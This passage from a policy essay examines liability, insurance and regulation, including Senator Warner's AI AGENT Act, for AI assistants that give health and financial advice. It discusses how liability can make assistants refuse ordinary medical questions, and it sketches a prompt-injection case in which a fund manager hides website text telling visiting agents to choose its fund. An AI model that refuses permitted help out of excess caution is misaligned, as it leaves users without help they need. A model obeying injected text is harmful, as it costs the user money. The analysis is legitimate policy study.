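Insurance reduces what a company itself pays when it is liable, but insurers can also make companies more careful. Suppose a clinic's assistant handles a million consultations a year, and one in 500,000 leads to a valid claim of $500,000. The expected cost is $1 million a year, and an insurer will charge somewhat more. If better testing would halve the claims and the insurer lowers the premium accordingly, the clinic saves money as long as the testing costs less than about $500,000 a year.

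An insurer can also require the clinic, for example, to keep logs, tell the insurer before changing models and have a doctor approve any change of dose. It can refuse to cover a use it considers too dangerous. A deductible, the part of each loss that the clinic pays itself, gives the clinic a further reason to avoid claims. These conditions can work faster than legislation because the insurer can change them at each renewal.

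Insurance doesn't automatically reward care. Doctors' malpractice premiums typically don't depend on their own claims records, which removes much of the incentive to avoid claims. An insurer needs claims data to tell good risks from bad ones and adjust premiums accordingly. If 500 customers go a year without a claim, the true annual rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, by the same 3/n rule that limits what auditors can conclude. The developer may then replace the model, making the data partly obsolete. Confidential settlements also hide the cost of the claims that do occur.

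Shared flaws are a bigger problem. Take an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will very rarely face more than 20, so it needs about $10 million of capital beyond the expected claims. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw would strike every one of them, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The insurer now needs $990 million of extra capital. If investors want 8% a year for putting up that money, each customer's share changes as follows:

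independent claims: ($10m + 0.08 × $10m) ÷ 1,000 = $10,800

one shared flaw: ($10m + 0.08 × $990m) ÷ 1,000 = $89,200

The expected harm is the same in both cases, but the premium is more than eight times as high. Real portfolios fall between these extremes, and an insurer can limit its exposure by covering customers who use different models or by capping its payouts. However, a cap leaves injured people without full compensation when the number of injuries is highest.

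### Exclusions and new policies

For years, many business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so insurers might have been covering it without charging for it. They have started to exclude it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business liability policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The clauses come from Verisk, which drafts much of the industry's wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional errors. A lawyer or adviser whose policy has such an exclusion might not be covered after relying on an assistant's mistake. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for AI exclusions in 2025, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

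Much of this caution comes from fear of correlated losses. In 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company whose AI agent gave wrong prices or diagnoses, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one developer's mistake. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, which would be small compared with the claims a widespread flaw could produce.

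Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London in April 2025. Armilla first tests the customer's model, and the policy covers losses if performance later falls well below the tested level. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers dropped from 95% to 85%. This encourages testing and monitoring, but it guarantees consistency more than quality, since an assistant that gave mediocre advice from the start has not deteriorated. The company behind the AIUC-1 standard also makes cover depend on passing its technical tests.

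These insurers repeatedly test the practitioner's actual performance with their own money at stake, which medical boards mostly do not do. But they care about harms that lead to claims, so an insurer has little reason to test whether an assistant quietly favours a partner's loans if the borrowers never notice. Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

Governments have dealt with catastrophic correlated losses before. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. In return, the law caps their liability. A similar pool among AI developers could compensate more victims than a single company could, and would give each developer a reason to watch the others. But a cap would weaken that incentive, and nobody yet has the claims data to set one sensibly.

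### Harms that lawsuits miss

Even with good law and full insurance, many people harmed by bad advice will get nothing, some because their losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit. The Air Canada customer recovered C$650 only because British Columbia has a cheap online tribunal and he was willing to argue his own case. New Jersey's bill would help by letting users recover their lawyers' fees when a provider violates the bill's specific requirements. A state can also sue on behalf of everybody, as the attorneys general have done.

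Proving causation is a harder obstacle, because civil courts usually require evidence that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 1,000 patients follow a bad schedule and 150 have seizures, but 100 of those patients would have had one anyway. The advice caused the other 50 seizures, so there is a one-in-three chance that it caused any particular one. On that evidence alone, none of the 150 patients can win, although the company injured 50 of them. If the schedule had caused 150 extra seizures, for a total of 250, the chance would be 60%, and all 250 patients could win, including the 100 whom the advice did not harm.

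Courts could instead award each patient in the first case a third of the damages, so that the company pays for roughly the harm it caused. Some courts have accepted such proportional awards, but only in limited circumstances. Stored conversations can help answer other questions about causation. In a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of a young man named Shamblin, his parents quote from his months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to McGuireWoods (2025). But a log cannot prove what the user would have done with different advice.

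Finally, a company cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are A, the deterrence condition becomes

b < p × min(S, A)

where min(S, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. Take a start-up with $50 million that risks causing $500 million of harm, with a 20% chance that a court will make it pay. The expected penalty is $10 million instead of $100 million, so the start-up has far too little reason to be careful.

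Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after the *Garcia* settlement and other suits. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, and remaining claimants have to compete with other creditors. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says that the company will close the platform if nobody makes an acceptable offer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's technology, so the technology may outlast the company that owed the damages. Compulsory insurance would leave more money for victims, provided that insurers were willing to sell enough of it.

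### People with no professional to ask

The most serious objection to heavy liability is that it could take useful advice away from people who have no alternative. Suppose that for every million health questions, an assistant prevents 300 serious injuries and causes 100. If the company must pay $200,000 for each injury the assistant causes, liability costs $20 per question, and the 300 injuries prevented do not reduce that amount. A company that offers the assistant free or for a small subscription would probably withdraw it, and there would be 200 more serious injuries for every million questions it would have answered.

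Liability could also lead a company to keep its assistant available but make it much less useful. Doctors who have been sued often order more tests and avoid some patients. Similarly, an assistant can refuse to discuss medicines or tell everyone to see a doctor. People who can afford a doctor lose little, but those who can't may guess what to do. Hardly anyone sues over advice they never received, so courts see harm from bad answers but almost none from refusals.

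Supporters of strict liability can reply that the company could buy insurance and spread the cost over all its users. That works if the cost is a few cents per question but not if it is $20. They are also right that poor users are the least able to bear an injury without compensation, and a purely statistical defence of the assistant leaves this out. A better reply is that the supposed benefits need evidence. Bean and colleagues found that the assistants of 2024 did not help people choose the right course of action. Newer ones may do far better, but a company that asks for lenient treatment because its advice saves lives should have to show this with evidence from real users.

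Choi's third condition is a version of the same objection, since he would relax strict liability once society depends on a service. Even then, the law need not excuse careless advice. A negligence rule would hold the company responsible for the injuries that reasonable care would have prevented. If asking about the patient's dose would have prevented 60 of the 100 injuries, the company can avoid most of its liability by having the assistant ask, and the assistant can go on answering. For general-purpose assistants, a negligence rule seems preferable to strict liability, provided the company has to produce its tests and logs. Otherwise, few patients could prove carelessness. The case for strict liability is stronger when a company sells a product as a replacement for a doctor and charges enough to insure it.

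The objection is much weaker against liability for disloyalty. A company can answer medical questions without taking secret commissions. By refusing them, it can avoid liability without making the assistant more timid, although it may lose revenue that helped keep the product free.

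## One case of disloyal advice, followed from breach to remedy

This section uses an invented case to show how far the existing rules for human advisers, and a bill now before the US Senate, would protect victims of disloyal advice. A user asks an AI assistant to find a better place for $100,000 of savings and authorises it to move the money. The assistant chooses a fund that costs 0.5 percentage points more a year than an otherwise equal one. The deployer told it to prefer this fund because the fund's manager pays the deployer a commission. Nobody has told the user about the commission.

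The user loses about $500 in the first year. If the cheaper fund grows by 5% a year and the chosen one by 4.5%, the gap reaches about $24,000 after twenty years. The balance keeps rising, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect anything. If the assistant gives the same advice to 200,000 users with the same savings, they lose a total of about $100 million in the first year. Suppose the deployer receives all of this as commission.

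### The same breach by a human adviser

Suppose a human investment adviser in the United States puts one client into this fund. Federal law makes the adviser a fiduciary, as the SEC explains in its 2019 interpretation, so the secret commission breaches the duty of loyalty. The choice of fund probably breaches the duty of care too. That duty includes giving advice in the client's best interest and monitoring the investment throughout the relationship, so the adviser should have noticed the cheaper fund at the start or later.

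Advisers must also describe their fees and conflicts of interest in a plain-language brochure, which is part of a public filing called Form ADV. The SEC does not accept a statement that an adviser "may" have a conflict if the conflict already exists. An adviser who leaves the commission out of the brochure commits a violation, and the SEC can prove it without showing that the fund was a poor choice.

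SEC staff can inspect an adviser's records without waiting for a complaint. In the early 2020s they examined about 15% of registered advisers a year. They favour firms that look risky, but if they had chosen at random, an adviser would have had a 44% chance of going five years without an examination. An examiner might find the payment in the adviser's accounts or in those of the fund's manager, whom the SEC usually regulates too. A payment through a relative's company would be harder to spot.

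The client can complain to the SEC, but would first have to compare the fund's fees with those of similar funds and suspect a motive. A colleague is more likely to know about the commission. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects, but only in cases with sanctions above $1 million, so there is little incentive to report an adviser who has only a few clients.

If the SEC establishes the breach, it can fine the adviser, demand the commission back, and suspend the adviser or bar them from the industry. The client has weaker options. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients generally cannot sue for damages under the federal statute on advisers, and few would bring a state-law claim for $500, so compensation often depends on the regulator.

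In 2018 the SEC tried to make up for its limited ability to detect such breaches. It offered to waive fines for advisers who admitted putting clients into a more expensive version of a fund, which paid the adviser a fee, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. By March 2019, 79 advisers had agreed to return more than $125 million. The breach was similar to the invented one, and the advisers' response suggests that examinations and complaints had left much of it uncorrected.

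### When software chose the investments

The SEC has enforced these duties against companies whose software managed clients' money. Its press release *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes an automated service that the broker Charles Schwab sold as having no advisory fee. The service kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's own analyses showed would earn clients less under most market conditions. Schwab profited by lending the cash through an affiliated bank. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients in its disclosures that the amount of cash was set by a disciplined method of building portfolios.

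Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients. The companies owed the duty of loyalty, so nobody had to decide whether the software could be disloyal. The decisive evidence was in internal analyses that clients could not see. The clients' class action, which alleged losses of up to $500 million, had failed a week earlier, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*.

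The $187 million settlement came seven years after the conduct began. About $52 million of it was Schwab's gains with interest, and the rest was a penalty. Under the deterrence condition, a company that expected to pay $187 million for a gain of $52 million would hold back only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 28%.

The same law probably covers the invented deployer, since it applies to businesses that are paid to advise others about securities, and a fund's shares are securities. The deployer might argue that its assistant is a general tool that only follows users' instructions. Until the SEC or a court rejected that argument, the deployer might not register, and no examiner would visit. The law also has a gap that matters more for assistants than for traditional advisers. If the assistant had instead moved the savings into a bank account with a poor interest rate, again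 for a commission, the rules for investment advisers would generally not apply, because an ordinary bank deposit is not a security.

### Whether the AI AGENT Act would cover the assistant

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would impose duties on AI agents in many kinds of online business. Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes four main parts of the introduced bill. Large online platforms would have to let users delegate their access to an agent of their choice, and to provide an interface that works for such agents. The agents would have duties like those of a fiduciary, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, would run a register of the companies that provide them.

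The June text, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls such an agent a "custodial user agent". To qualify, the software must have the user's express authorisation to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft counts personal finance among the services a platform can provide.

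The invented assistant is therefore covered if it moves the $100,000 out of an account at one of the country's largest banks, but probably not if the user keeps that money at a small credit union. The test appears to depend on the size of the platform where the agent acts, so even an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could owe the duties to only some of them.

An assistant that only recommends the fund and leaves the user to make the transfer would also fall outside the definition, even though a user who follows the recommendation loses the same $500. Genasci Smith and colleagues proposed this limit for fiduciary duties, and it excludes most of what people now ask assistants about money.

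The draft bill could leave users unprotected in two other ways. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address agents that operate the user's own browser and so appear to the platform as the user. The bill's definition seems broad enough to put duties on these agents, but they would have to register only before using the special interface. The FTC may also be unable to act if the deployer is a bank, because federal law largely keeps the agency from policing banks. The bill lifts such limits only for communications carriers, such as telephone companies.

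Assume from here on that the savings are at a very large bank and that an independent company offers the assistant through the interface.

### Duties that users cannot sign away

The draft forbids an agent from managing a user's financial accounts to benefit itself at the user's expense. The agent must also avoid harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, follow the user's instructions, and do nothing that would reasonably surprise the user. The invented transfer breaks all of these rules, though the first applies less clearly because the commission goes to the deployer, and the agent is software that cannot be paid. A court would probably interpret the first rule to cover the deployer's gain, and the bans on foreseeable harm and on surprising the user would apply in any case.

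The agent must also use the care, skill and diligence of an "ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. It is unclear whether that means a prudent adviser or a prudent friend helping with the paperwork. Either should have noticed that an equivalent fund cost less, but the difference would matter for harder questions about tax or pensions.

Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive these duties. That makes the bill stricter about consent than the SEC's rule, which lets clients give informed consent to a conflict of interest. The bill is more lenient about secrecy, because the draft's list of duties doesn't include telling the user about commissions. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary by Warner's office, suggests that agents could earn money from affiliate links if they don't put their own interests above the user's. A secret commission on a fund that was no worse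 than the alternatives might therefore be lawful, although the traditional fiduciary rule would forbid it.

A deployer would have to register with the FTC before its agent used a platform's interface. The FTC could let it register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. If the agent can operate during that time, as the wording seems to allow, the 200,000 users could lose about $49 million before an outsider evaluated the registration.

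### Who would notice

The draft would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and give them to users on request. In this case, the record would include the assistant's transfer of $100,000 into a particular fund on a particular day, which the user already knows about. The draft wouldn't require the record to include the funds the assistant rejected or who was paying the deployer. The user could prove the transfer with the record, but would need other evidence to discover the breach.

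Other parties would see different parts of the evidence.

| Who | What they might see | What they could do | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The transfer and the fund's published fees | Complain to the FTC, or revoke the agent's authority | Has no reason to suspect a commission |
| Certifier | The deployer's instructions and contracts, if it asks for them | Withdraw its certificate | The deployer can hide the contract and may be a paying customer |
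| The user's bank | Thousands of customers' agents moving money into one fund | Complain to the FTC, or block an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud | Cannot see the commission, and may not exclude agents unfairly |
| Competing deployer | Odd recommendations when it tests the assistant | Complain to the FTC, or advertise a better service | Regulators may discount a rival's complaint |
| FTC | Contracts and internal messages, once it investigates | Deregister the deployer and seek penalties | Needs a reason to look, and enough staff |

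The bank is in the best position to notice the pattern, which is an advantage of routing agents through a known interface. It also has a motive to report the pattern, because it is losing deposits. The FTC would have to distinguish the bank's justified complaints from attempts to keep customers away from outside agents.

Certification could make the FTC's work harder. The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that an agent complies with its duties, so the FTC would have to produce evidence against a certified agent. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* points out that certification would not be an absolute defence. If someone found the commission contract, a copy would probably overcome the presumption.

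The draft bars any certifier that a single agent provider or large platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. A certifier that earned a fifth of its revenue from each of five deployers would pass this test, even though all its revenue came from companies it was assessing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a certifier would be lenient.

### Penalties and compensation

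Once the FTC had proof, it could deregister the deployer, which would end the assistant's access to large platforms through their interfaces. That would stop further transfers, but the money already in the expensive fund would stay there until each user moved it. Users who relied on the assistant to pay bills would also need a replacement.

The draft treats a breach as a violation of an FTC rule, for which courts can impose a civil penalty of more than $50,000 if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The draft also requires the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation, so with 200,000 users the maximum penalty would exceed $10 billion. If a court counted the whole scheme as one violation, the maximum would be about $50,000, which is negligible beside $100 million in commissions.

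In theory, a $10 billion penalty would deter the deployer even if the chance of paying it were only slightly above 1%. But courts must consider a company's ability to pay, and a deployer with $1 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the chance of paying would have to exceed 10% to deter it. Actual penalties are also usually far below the maximum.

Penalties go to the government. To compensate users, the FTC could ask a court for refunds or damages under its existing powers over rule violations, but it generally has to sue within three years of the violation. The Schwab settlement came more than three years after the misleading disclosures ended, so an equally slow FTC case could leave users without compensation unless the company had agreed to extend the deadline. The draft bill does not let users sue under it themselves. State law would still apply where it is consistent with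 the bill, but with $500 at stake, the obstacles to private suits would remain.

The SEC might be the better agency for the 200,000 users in this case to turn to, but the bill does little to connect it with the FTC. The FTC would have to coordinate its regulations with three financial regulators, but not with the SEC, whose chair would only join a working group on harms that agents cause.

### Honest mistakes and manipulated agents

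The case is relatively easy because the deployer took a secret payment. Davis Wright Tremaine mainly criticises the bill for having no rule for dividing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs far more than expected. Existing rules on unauthorised payments and cancelled contracts only partly fit such cases, and the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

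Suppose instead that nobody pays the deployer, but the fund's manager hides text on its website telling visiting agents to choose its fund. This is called prompt injection, and it works because language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read. The user loses the same $500. The deployer gained nothing, so it has not put its own interests first, and the question is whether a careful agent would have resisted the trick. The draft puts no duty on the fund's manager, though fraud laws might apply. If the website only described the fund in words that happen to make AI models more likely to choose it, it would be hard to separate advertising from manipulation.

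Biometric Update reports that Warner asked the Treasury how existing law divides such losses and what protection a customer has when an agent makes a mistake or falls for a fraud. The bill's working group would study fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents, but its task is to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government. That part of the draft doesn't mention harm to users.

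At a hearing in September, another senator, Josh Hawley, promoted a planned bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such a bill would help a company hacked by an agent, but probably not a saver whose agent chose badly.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) doubts that the tools to enforce the bill exist yet. She argues that a reliable record of an agent's reasons for acting would help to expose one that secretly worked for someone else, but nobody can yet produce such a record. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. An agent also has to guess what its user wants, and a plausible wrong guess can look much like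 favouritism.

Her last point is a serious difficulty for most purchases, but less so in the invented case, where the funds differ only in cost. A real deployer would say that the funds differed in other ways, perhaps that the expensive one avoided oil companies and so suited a user who had once mentioned the climate. The FTC would then need the contract and the deployer's instructions, or a comparison of the assistant's choices with and without the commission. None of this evidence depends on the assistant's account of its own reasoning, so the lack of reliable explanations weakens enforcement but does not make it impossible.

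Goodman also questions whether the FTC would be independent enough to run the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. A president could press the FTC to deregister a disfavoured company or to overlook a friendly one's commissions. Regulators may also struggle to enforce the rules on access. Goodman notes that the European Union has had difficulty enforcing similar requirements against Apple and Meta.

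She still sees a point in the bill because she thinks Congress can advance auditing methods if it also builds the institutions to develop them. This is a reasonable defence of starting early, but in the meantime users might trust a registered agent more than the checks on it justify.

### The case for the bill and its prospects

The bill's supporters want competition to prevent some of the disloyalty that enforcement handles badly. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Warner's office warns that without the bill, dominant platforms could shut out competing agents or steer users towards their own products. In Goodman's example, an Amazon customer could bring an outside agent to the site or use Amazon's Alexa, which would have to serve her interests. Goodman compares the idea to rules that let people keep their phone number when they change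 phone companies.

A competing agent could help the hypothetical user by reviewing the savings and pointing out the cheaper fund. Switching would then correct the breach without an investigation. But this remedy works only if the second agent is loyal, and a user who suspects nothing may never ask for a second opinion.

The bill could also change how deployers earn money. It bans the use of customers' data for advertising, profiling or sale, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects its duties to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees. That would remove some conflicts of interest before they led to bad advice, though poorer users might lose access to free agents. Some such rule is clearly needed, because an agent may hold a user's passwords and bank access. In *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, the Consumer Federation of America complains that agents get more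 data, trust and access with "even less responsibility".

Even with weak enforcement, a duty that covers savings accounts, shopping and travel as well as securities would fill a gap, because it would give regulators a breach to prosecute. The most useful amendments for this case would be modest: requiring deployers to disclose every payment connected with a recommendation and enter it in the user's record, and applying the duties to banks of any size.

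Congress has little time to make them. The official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day he introduced it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then will lapse. A senator would have to reintroduce this one, and the committee would start again. Warner's earlier ACCESS Act is not an encouraging precedent. He first introduced it in 2019 to let people delegate control of their social media accounts, and Goodman notes that Congress never adopted it.

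Even if a new Congress quickly passed the same text, the law would take effect only when the FTC issued its regulations or a year after enactment, whichever came first. Until then, a user whose assistant chose the expensive fund would have to rely on the SEC treating the deployer as an investment adviser, or on state law.
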